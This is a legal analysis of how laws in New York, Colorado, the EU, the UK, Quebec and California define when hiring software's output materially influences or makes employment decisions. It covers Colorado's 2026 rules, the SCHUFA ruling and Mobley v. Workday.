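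Where there are no stated weights, an employer can describe almost any process as a holistic judgment in which no factor dominates, as the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp predicted. The firm thought false descriptions would be hard to uncover and harder to prove. BSA asked whether a company whose users can override a score must keep records showing that those users do not rely on it alone. Because the draft rules did not mention such records, BSA understood that they were not required, and the list of changes in the final rules does not mention the point. Without these records, an inspector has little evidence beyond the employer's own account of how its recruiters make decisions.

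The rules are even harder to apply to text written by a language model. Their examples of output are all labels, ranks, scores or yes-or-no recommendations, which an employer can in principle give a weight. A summary of a résumé may contain none of these. Under the rules, "strong match" would count as a prediction, but a summary that only describes the applicant's experience is probably not a simplified output, however much it sways the recruiter. The employer might not need an audit even if a recruiter read 400 such summaries and chose ten people to interview without opening any of the résumés.

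## Does the output change the outcome? Colorado's "materially influence" test

New York's tests compare the weight of a software score with that of each of the other criteria. An output triggers Colorado's law only if it was more than a de minimis factor in a decision about someone and also affected the outcome.

### The Act that never took effect

Colorado passed its first AI Act in 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 targeted the Act as "excessive State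 regulation". In April 2026 xAI sued to have the Act declared unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of xAI. Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It had passed both chambers by 9 May, according to Proskauer, another law firm, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

Lawyers' summaries of the case don't make clear whether xAI argues that the law is too vague. Such a claim would bear directly on the functional verbs, because the US Constitution requires a law that carries penalties to give people fair notice of what it covers. xAI would also have to rework any vagueness argument against "substantial factor" now that the legislature has repealed those words.

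Whether the law can be enforced is nearly as unclear. KPA's *Colorado Workplace Compliance News Resources*, a compliance company's guide, dates a federal court's temporary order against enforcing the 2024 Act to 27 April 2026, and treats the new statute as removing the litigation's immediate practical effect. But Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reported in December that enforcement remains on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge. If so, the new law will take effect on 1 January 2027 before anyone can enforce it. The statute applies to decisions made from that date, so an employer that waits for the ruling before complying could later have to answer for decisions made in the meantime.

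Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision granting this grace period expires in 2030.

### What the definition requires

Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in the column *A view from DC*, describes Colorado's approach as "nesting-doll definitions". The outer definition is ADMT, which covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Unlike Ontario's definition of AI, it does not require the software to infer anything, so the forklift filter seems to qualify unless it falls under an exclusion for databases.

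The inner one is "covered ADMT", which triggers the duties because someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly gave "materially influence" two conditions, both of which must hold:

- the output is a "non-de minimis factor" used in making the decision
- the output affects the outcome, for example by limiting the options, by ranking, scoring, classifying or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision

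Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Whether a factor changes the outcome depends on more than its weight. If two finalists are level on everything except a software score that makes up 1 per cent of the total mark, that score decides who gets the job. But suppose an interview counts for 60 per cent, the software score counts for 40 per cent and the pass mark is 70. An applicant who gets 40 out of 100 in the interview has 24 points from it, so even a perfect software score would raise the total only to 64.

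Whether the software affected the outcome for that second applicant depends on how one reads the list of verbs. On a strict reading, an output affects an outcome only if a different output could have changed it, and here none could. But the list ends with altering *how* a decision is made, which concerns the process. On a reading that includes the process, scoring an applicant affects the outcome, whatever the total. The strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "affects the outcome", but it is hard to apply because nobody can rerun a hiring round without the software.

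It also fits badly with the duty to notify. An employer has to tell people about covered ADMT before using it to materially influence a decision, but at that point the employer can't know whether the output will change anything. The practical answer is to notify every applicant the software evaluates.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new wording is stricter than the old. Goodwin thought a "non-de minimis factor" was probably a lower bar than a "substantial factor". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, which analysed the work group proposal that used the same wording, concluded the opposite, because under the 2024 Act a system only had to assist a decision and be *capable* of altering it. Both have a point, because the new law accepts a smaller contribution from the software but requires it to affect the outcome, whereas the old law required only that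 it could.

The definition does not address the role of the person making the decision, as the privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) points out. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, complained that the Act does not distinguish a fully automated process from one in which a reviewer considers the output and can override it. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, called the threshold significantly lower than California's, which is met only by technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

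### The exempt verbs

Byte Back counts sixteen technologies that the Act excludes from the definition of ADMT. Most are ordinary infrastructure, such as firewalls, data storage and spell-checkers, and chatbots have a limited exclusion. The exclusion that matters most in hiring covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to do one or more of the following for "human review of administrative processing": summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information.

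Read literally, the closing phrase would make the exclusion cover very little of what recruiters do, because a recruiter who reads a résumé summary is reviewing an applicant, not administrative processing. The drafters may have meant "human review *or* administrative processing", but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 repeated the phrase unchanged.

"Solely" refers to how someone uses the tool, so a recruiter who asks a chatbot to condense a résumé is within the exclusion even though the same chatbot could rank the whole pool. If the recruiter then asks it which five applicants look strongest, the chatbot becomes ADMT. The words "used by an individual" may limit the exclusion further, because a program that runs automatically on every incoming application has no obvious individual user.

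The exclusion takes a tool out of the definition of ADMT, so how much the recruiter relies on the output is irrelevant. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) states explicitly that an exempt tool is not ADMT and that only ADMT output can materially influence a decision. An employer whose recruiter picks interviewees from 400 summaries alone could therefore fall outside Colorado's law as well as New York's, as long as the tool only summarised.

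The scope of the exclusion therefore depends largely on what counts as summarising. The same notice proposed defining an "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the software reaches. "Ten years of warehouse work" is none of these, "extensive warehouse experience" is arguably a characterisation, and "strong match for the role" is clearly an opinion. If a single characterisation takes a tool outside the exclusion, few summaries written by a language model will qualify, but if summarising includes some characterising, a vendor could put considerable evaluation into a summary and stay exempt. The draft rules did not settle which reading applies. The purpose of the law favours drawing the line at judgments about suitability, since those serve the same function as a score.

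Routing raises a similar problem. A program that sends applications to recruiters by region only routes them. If it instead sends promising applications to a recruiter and the rest to a folder that nobody opens, it still routes them, but it also has to judge who is promising and constrains whom the recruiter can choose, so it is hard to say that the employer uses it solely to route.

Three of the six verbs also appear in a separate exclusion from "consequential decision". An action is excluded if an ADMT summarises, organises or presents information for human review and does not produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A tool that only summarises is not ADMT at all, so this exclusion makes sense only for tools that do something else as well, such as a summariser that also produces a score nobody relies on.

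### Terms defined through each other

The Act defines "materially influence" as something that an output does to a consequential decision. It then excludes several activities from "consequential decision" if they do not materially influence certain things. Routine scheduling and workflow management are excluded only if they do not materially influence such things as a person's selection for a job. Narrow procedural tasks are excluded if they neither generate a prediction or inference about a person nor materially influence "a consequential decision". To classify an action, an employer therefore has to know whether it materially influences a consequential decision, which depends on the definition the employer is trying to apply.

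An employer might use software that books interviews and offers the earliest times to the highest-scoring applicants, then stop interviewing when it finds someone suitable. Whether the booking order is routine scheduling depends on whether it materially influences selection.

An employer can usually avoid this circularity by starting from a decision that nobody disputes is consequential, such as who gets the job, and working backwards. Here the booking order influenced that decision, because the applicants offered late times never had an interview. The definition of a consequential decision also covers any decision that "relates to" a person's selection for employment, which is broad enough to include shortlisting.

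The second difficulty is harder to remove. The definition of "materially influence" applies only to an ADMT output, but other parts of the Act use the phrase for business processes, bug fixes and the outcomes of pricing decisions. A court could give the words their ordinary meaning there, since the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires". The phrase would then have a technical meaning in some provisions and a looser one in others, and a rule explaining the technical meaning might not settle the looser one.

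### How small is de minimis?

The Act required the attorney general to make rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but made rules on "materially influence" optional. In August 2026, the attorney general's Department of Law published two candidate standards for the term and asked the public to choose between them. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, called them the lower and the higher threshold.

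Under the lower standard, which the Colorado Department of Law called Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the higher one, Standard 2, an output is de minimis whenever it is not a substantial factor. The department listed considerations under each.

| | Trivial-impact standard (Standard 1) | Substantial-factor standard (Standard 2) |
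|---|---|---|
| If other factors counted for more | The output is not de minimis for that reason alone | The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence the decision-maker used | Whether they reviewed the output before deciding, and whether they saw the primary evidence or only the output | Whether they reviewed and analysed other information independent of the output |
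| Agreement | Whether the decision matches the output | Whether the other information also fits the outcome |
| The decision-maker's position | Whether their judgment was independent of the output | Whether they understood the subject and had authority to make or change the decision |
| Relative weight | Not listed | Whether the output played a significantly smaller role than the other information |

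If a score worth 1 per cent breaks the tie between two finalists, it has more than a trivial impact on the outcome, so the trivial-impact standard probably covers it. But the score is probably de minimis under the substantial-factor standard, because everything else about the finalists played a far larger role in the decision.

The substantial-factor standard also differs from New York's test. New York does not cover a score worth 49 per cent beside an interview worth 51 per cent, but Colorado probably would, because the interview's role would have to be *significantly* larger to exclude the score. Colorado might not cover a score worth 20 per cent beside eight criteria worth 10 per cent each, which New York does cover. Colorado's wording refers to "other relevant factors", and if an employer may add them together, their 80 per cent is significantly larger than the software's 20.

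The text reasonably supports either standard. The substantial-factor standard stretches the phrase "de minimis", because it covers every factor that is less than substantial, including those that are more than trivial in ordinary usage. It also brings back words that the legislature had just repealed, though this matters less than it seems to, because the 2024 Act gave "substantial factor" a weak meaning. On the other hand, the Act separately excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", so if "de minimis" means only trivial or incidental, the condition about factors adds little. On balance, the trivial-impact standard seems the more natural reading of "de minimis", but the question is close enough that a court might well accept either.

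The choice also affects whether human involvement matters for coverage. The substantial-factor standard depends largely on the reviewer's knowledge, authority and independent analysis, which are close to the elements of California's definition of human involvement. Colorado's legislature had put no such test in the coverage definition and had treated human review mainly as a remedy that rejected applicants can request. It makes some sense to spare an employer that remedy if a competent person has already reviewed the application properly. But the applicant then also loses the notice, the explanation and the right to correct wrong data, and cannot check whether the first review was any good.

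### The presumption and the evidence that rebuts it

Both August standards came with the same presumption. The department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it constrained a set of options, set a threshold, or produced a rank, score, recommendation or other inference that:

- pertains to the individual whom the decision is about
- was reviewed by the decision-maker, or used to screen the data that reached the decision-maker, before or during the process
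- is "consistent with the outcome" of the decision

This is the biggest practical difference from New York, where an inspector has little to go on if the employer lacks records. Under the Colorado presumption, missing records hurt the employer, who has to show that the output did not matter. But the Act's duty to keep records for three years applies only to deployers, meaning those who deploy *covered* ADMT. An employer that believes its tool is not covered has no duty to keep the records it would need to prove it.

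The evidence that could rebut the presumption differed. Under the trivial-impact standard an employer could show that the decision-maker:

- recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output
- never viewed the output
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output
- decided on some other documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade point average

Other persuasive evidence of independent judgment would count too. Under this list, an employer benefits from arranging its process well. If recruiters mark each résumé before they see the software's score, the employer has that evidence as soon as they finish.

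One item on the list conflicts with the presumption. If software removes 350 of 400 applications before a recruiter sees any, it has screened the data that reached the decision-maker, which triggers the presumption. But the recruiter never viewed the software's output on those 350, which is on the list as evidence of no influence. A court would probably not accept this evidence for people whom the software alone had rejected, but the wording allows the argument.

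The substantial-factor standard offered no such opening. To rebut the presumption, an employer would have to show that the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, that this information was consistent with the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the authority and understanding to decide on that basis. The department joined these items with "and", which suggests that it expected all of them. Nobody reviewed any information about the 350, so the employer could not rebut the presumption for them. Despite its higher threshold, the substantial-factor standard is stricter for software that rejects people before anyone has looked at them. For applicants whom a recruiter working down a ranked list never reaches, it is also clearer than New York's rules.

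The requirement that the other information be consistent with the outcome is weak. In a strong field, a qualified applicant's résumé is consistent with either hiring or rejecting them, so an employer could meet the requirement in almost any competitive hiring round.

### The arguments over the rules

The department published a revised draft on 6 October that adopted the substantial-factor standard. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the choice and credited the draft with accepting consistently applied hard cut-offs and other contemporaneous records as rebuttal evidence. The department had therefore combined the higher threshold with some of the evidence associated with the lower one.

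The Chamber still objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on its behalf that "consistent with the outcome" confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, which penalises the software for being accurate. Crenshaw added that the statute requires an output to *affect* the outcome, not merely agree with it.

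Suppose software labels 200 of 400 applicants "recommended" and the other 200 "not recommended", and a recruiter sees the labels, ignores them and chooses 50 people to interview. If the labels have nothing to do with the recruiter's reasons, about 25 of the 50 will be labelled "recommended", and about 175 of the 350 rejected applicants will be labelled "not recommended". Label and decision will match in about 200 cases, or more if the software is better. The presumption applies to every match, although the labels had no effect.

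So agreement alone is poor evidence of influence, but a presumption only settles who has to produce evidence, and the employer is by far the best placed to do that. The attorney general cannot know what a recruiter was thinking, and the applicant usually does not know that a score existed. The Chamber wanted to remove the trigger and make the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review the standard. That would fit the statute's two conditions better, but if the attorney general had to prove a lack of independent review in each case, the employers that kept the worst records would be the hardest to catch.

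The Chamber also asked the department to confirm that the law does not cover tools applying fixed human criteria, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" cut-offs, because they exercise no discretion. That would exempt the forklift filter. But the statute does not make discretion a condition, and the filter settles the outcome for every applicant who does not include the phrase. Allowing documented cut-offs as evidence does not obviously help such a tool either, because in the August draft, at least, the cut-off had to be a factor *other* than the output, and when software applies the cut-off, the two are the same.

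Other trade groups wanted even more room for human decisions. CCIA proposed a presumption that general-purpose AI tools do not trigger the Act where a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. Nearly every recruiter formally has that authority, so an employer could be presumed exempt even if its recruiter pasted 400 résumés into a chatbot, asked for the best ten and interviewed exactly those. SIFMA asked the department to recognise that automated "out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. That request is reasonable if a person then properly examines every case the software sets aside, but in hiring the sorting often determines which applications a person examines at all.

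Consumer groups worried that deployers would evade their duties. Before the department had published any draft rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the advocacy group Fairplay commented jointly that strong rules could close some of the loopholes they saw in the statute. By the hearing on 26 October they considered the proposed rules a positive step, but Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

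The trade groups' proposals show why that concern is serious. The Act mostly requires notice, explanation and a chance to have a person reconsider, and an applicant cannot use any of these without knowing that software played a part. If an employer wrongly concludes that its tool is not covered, the applicant never learns enough to complain. If an employer notifies applicants when it did not have to, it does some extra paperwork and, at worst, a review that it did not owe. This difference favours broad coverage, though less strongly as the duties grow. Crenshaw objected, for example, that the October draft would make deployers name their data sources, down to particular brokers, schools and social media companies.

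Business groups in technology, banking and other industries also complained at the hearing about conflicts with existing law and the short time left to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The department had said only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this statement does not bind future enforcement decisions and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

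### The rules adopted in November

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, but they were not yet final as of early December, according to Staney. Under the adopted text that Staney quotes, an output is presumed to materially influence a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process".

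That trigger no longer includes "consistent with the outcome". Instead, a decision inconsistent with the output is now one kind of evidence that can rebut the presumption. This answers the Chamber's complaint about correlation, but it also widens the presumption, which is not what the Chamber wanted. In the example of the 400 labelled applicants, the August wording would have triggered the presumption in about 200 cases. The adopted wording triggers it in all 400, because the recruiter saw every label, and leaves the employer to rebut it.

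The rest of the evidence follows the substantial-factor standard. The person deciding must have independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the output, with the authority and expertise to do so. The rules add that this person must have had "the time reasonably necessary". An employer whose system logs show that a recruiter cleared 400 ranked résumés in two hours, or 18 seconds each, would have trouble meeting that time requirement.

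In the department's hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees the AI's score for each one. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the rebuttal fails. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, concluded that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

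Employers therefore have some control over whether a tool is covered. Two companies could buy the same product and show recruiters the same scores, and only the one that documents a real review would be outside the law. The provider cannot decide this through its contract or marketing. An employer that would rather not assemble evidence for each applicant can treat the tool as covered and comply. It would then have to give rejected applicants an explanation within 30 days. If they ask, it would also have to provide a human review to the extent commercially reasonable, and finish it within 45 days without help from AI.

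SB 26-189 also divides fault between developers and deployers when a decision influenced by covered ADMT breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The developer is liable only to the extent that its technology materially influenced the decision, so an employer that has persuaded the attorney general that a score was de minimis would find it hard to persuade a court in a discrimination lawsuit that the developer should share the blame.

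## Did a person make the decision? Tests in the EU, UK, Quebec and California

Under Colorado's adopted rules, an employer can rebut the presumption of influence by showing that a competent person reviewed the application independently. Under privacy laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Quebec and California, the person's role determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply at all. They generally do not apply if a person really made the decision, even if software contributed a good deal.

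### Article 22 of the GDPR

Legal limits on solely automated decisions are older than modern AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a French law of 1978 that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A European directive of 1995 turned this into a general right, which the GDPR kept in Article 22. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

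The rule covers hiring. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision with significant effects.

Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban. An employer may not make a solely automated decision of this kind unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant give their views, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

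Under 2017 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer can't escape the ban by having someone click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Rijo quotes the guidelines as requiring human involvement that is "not a token review", so a recruiter who approves every rejection without thinking doesn't count. That requirement leaves open whether a recruiter counts if they think about each case but still nearly always follow the software.

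### How a credit score became a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a similar problem in a case about loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sends lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

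The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the judges applied the three conditions in Article 22:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
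- It must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.
- It must affect the person significantly. The German court had found that when a score is too low, the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU held that the credit score was itself a decision when it "plays a determining role" in whether the bank grants credit, because the score met all three conditions.

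The judges treated the score as the decision, so "solely" applied only to SCHUFA's calculation, in which no person took part. The bank's behaviour mattered only as evidence of how seriously the score affected OQ, and for that it was enough that the bank drew "strongly" on the score. If the judges had treated the bank's refusal as the decision, "solely" would have applied to what happened at the bank, and a loan officer who properly considered the file could have taken the case outside Article 22.

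The CJEU chose this reading partly to close a gap. If the score counted only as a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one but generally would not have the information.

Commentators saw the first condition as the doubtful one. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. It was less clear that a score could be a decision. On that point the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks behave rather than examining the banks themselves, so a court that found lenders using scores more loosely could reach a different result. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* describes the ruling as covering customers who base decisions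 "solely on the score value". That is narrower than the judgment, because a lender can draw strongly on a score and still consider other things.

### Recommending and deciding after SCHUFA

The SCHUFA ruling weakens the distinction between software that recommends and software that decides. A résumé score already amounts to a decision if the employer sets the program to reject everyone below 65. After the ruling, it could also count as one if recruiters themselves reject nearly everyone below 65 out of habit.

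Two employers could therefore use identical software and get different legal results. Suppose recruiters at one company reject 97 of every 100 applicants who score below 65, and recruiters at another reject 60 of every 100. The judgment gives no percentage, but "almost all cases" fits the first company much better. Even 97 rejections would not prove that the score caused them, because applicants with low scores may also have weak résumés. The US Chamber of Commerce raised the same objection to Colorado's presumption. The CJEU did not have to address this problem because the German court had already found that lenders drew strongly on the score.

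Whether the ruling extends to hiring software is less certain. SCHUFA collects data for its own purposes and supplies scores to separate companies, whereas a hiring vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf. The employer can require the vendor by contract to supply an explanation, so the gap that worried the CJEU may not arise. The judges also linked the danger of evasion to situations with "three stakeholders". But their broad reading of "decision" rests on the GDPR's wording, which doesn't depend on how many companies take part. The argument for applying the ruling is strongest when a vendor scores people with its own model and keeps the weights secret from employers, because a rejected applicant is then in much the same position as OQ.

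### Later rulings and the proposal to change Article 22

The CJEU's February 2025 ruling on explanations also concerned credit scoring. According to Rijo, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to withhold something as a trade secret, it must submit the claim to an authority or a court rather than simply refuse, as SCHUFA did. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

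In the most expensive dispute over Article 22, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began with a complaint from a human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. It also treated temporary suspension as significant, because a blocked driver cannot earn.

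Uber contests the facts, telling reporters that the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. The dispute, over incidents from 2018 to 2022, is therefore largely about whether a person took part. A company in that position needs records from the time showing who reviewed each case.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would have helped employers who want to reject applicants automatically, since anyone can now object that a recruiter could have read the résumé. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the change. The digital rights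 network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped it.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes several GDPR amendments in that position, none of them to Article 22. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before the two could negotiate, so the existing text remains in force.

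### The UK: "no meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The more a recruiter relies on a software profile of the applicant, the harder it should be to call the recruiter's involvement meaningful. UK courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after Brexit, but this requirement directs them to the same facts.

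The Act also changed the default, so UK employers may now make significant decisions by software alone, except where restrictions on sensitive data apply. They must provide safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. An employer whose software rejects applicants therefore needs these safeguards in the UK, whereas in the EU it first needs an exception to the ban. That gives UK employers less reason to add a reviewer merely to stay outside the definition.

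The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, a chapter of that draft, uses "decision" broadly to cover any conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *New ICO guidance on ADM* that the draft cites recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. A recommendation can therefore also be a decision in the UK, provided its effect is significant.

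Software that only applies rules a person has already set, such as a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type, falls outside the draft's definition, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The exact-match forklift filter is similar, so it probably makes no decision of its own. A learned score with a cut-off of 65 is different because the model's scores determine who falls below the cut-off, even though a person chose it.

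In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which deals with recruitment, the test is whether a reviewer who is competent to judge the case and free to change the result can really influence it "before it is applied". Hearing appeals from rejected applicants therefore does not make the original rejection a human decision. Employers often seem to misjudge this. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's key finding that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions.

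### Quebec: "exclusively"

Since September 2023, Quebec's private-sector privacy act has required a business to tell people when it uses their personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing" of that information. On request, the business must also disclose the information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. The person must be able to submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision.

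Quebec's rule covers decisions without a significant effect, which the EU's does not, but it is milder because it does not ban anything. The act does not specify how much a person must do before processing stops being "exclusively" automated. On a literal reading, almost any human contribution would be enough. A court could still disregard token approval on the ground that it adds nothing to the decision, as the European authorities do, although the act has no equivalent of the UK's word "meaningful".

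Quebec's wording would also make it harder to reach the SCHUFA result. The business that makes the decision must notify the person no later than when it informs them of that decision, which assumes that the same business makes the decision and communicates it. A credit agency that sends a score to a bank usually tells the borrower nothing. The deadline is also hard to apply in hiring, because many employers never reply to unsuccessful applicants.

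### California's three conditions and its second threshold

Two California agencies have each issued a set of rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) issued the privacy rules, whose duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision, such as whom to hire, must notify people beforehand, let them opt out in many cases and explain the decision on request.

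"Substantially replace" sounds like a matter of degree, but its definition turns on the reviewer. It means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. The law firm Kegler Brown sets out what the reviewer must do for the involvement to count:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
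- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

Because a reviewer must meet all three conditions, the weight of a score matters much less than in New York. An employer can use a score that makes up 90 per cent of an applicant's mark and stay outside the rules if a trained recruiter analyses the whole application and is free to depart from the result. If the recruiter has never learned what the score means, the tool may be ADMT even though the recruiter read every résumé. If a recruiter opens only the top 30 of 400 files, there is no human involvement for the other 370 applicants, however carefully the recruiter reviewed the first 30.

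The employment law firm Littler says California's rules may cover even simple software, such as an algorithm that screens out applicants who lack a certification. The forklift filter could therefore be ADMT in California, although it probably makes no decision under the UK's draft guidance. Littler adds that meaningful human involvement can exempt such tools entirely.

The CPPA started with a much broader definition. An early draft, reproduced by the compliance vendor Syrenis, included technology used to "facilitate human decisionmaking". A later draft narrowed this to "substantially facilitate", meaning use of the output as "a key factor" in a person's decision. One commenter objected that California's privacy statute does not authorise rules on human decisions merely because technology informs them, giving medical diagnostics as an example. In the final text, the technology must replace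 the human decision, at least substantially, and the law firm Freshfields emphasises that facilitating a decision is no longer enough. New York's drafting also moved from tools that assist people towards tools that take over from them.

California's other set of rules still covers systems that only facilitate a human decision. California's Civil Rights Council amended its regulations under the state's employment discrimination law, effective 1 October 2025. The amended regulations define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job or a promotion. Their examples include searching résumés for particular terms or patterns, which is also how the withdrawn Illinois proposal described screening.

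A résumé score that a qualified recruiter reviews properly can thus be covered by California's civil rights rules but not its privacy rules. The privacy rules let people avoid or question automated decisions, which is less necessary if a person decides. The civil rights rules concern discrimination, and a biased score can harm an applicant through a recruiter who trusts it. They also require employers to keep data from these systems for four years, and they make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defense against a claim.

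An employer that appoints a trained reviewer to avoid the privacy duties might still have to produce the stored scores and hiring results in a discrimination case. Those records would show how often the reviewer had departed from the software's scores.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California raises the related question of whether a hiring software provider can be responsible for rejections that its customers say were their own decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools, and that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers control hiring.

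In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let much of the case proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. On the facts alleged, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote. The rejection Mobley received at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, supported this conclusion.

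As in SCHUFA, a software company cannot avoid responsibility just by pointing out that its customer has the last word. But the CJEU called the score a decision, while Judge Lin relied on the function that employers had handed over, so she did not have to find that Workday's software made the final choice. She contrasted this with rote application, which suggests that a vendor whose program merely ran the employer's forklift rule would have a better defence.

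In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to go ahead as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants whom Workday's HiredScore AI features had processed. These rulings decided who could bring the claims and on what legal theory, but not whether the software discriminated against anyone.

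### Is human involvement a good place to draw the line?

One argument for these tests is that the rights attached to automated decisions mostly give people access to a human who can listen and change the result, and an applicant whose case a competent recruiter has already considered needs them less. In evidence that the UK Parliament published on the 2025 Act, opponents of relaxing Article 22 called the human in the loop "not a panacea" but a working safety net. Exempting decisions that people really make also gives employers a reason to provide a human reviewer, and it avoids regulating every professional who consults a computer.

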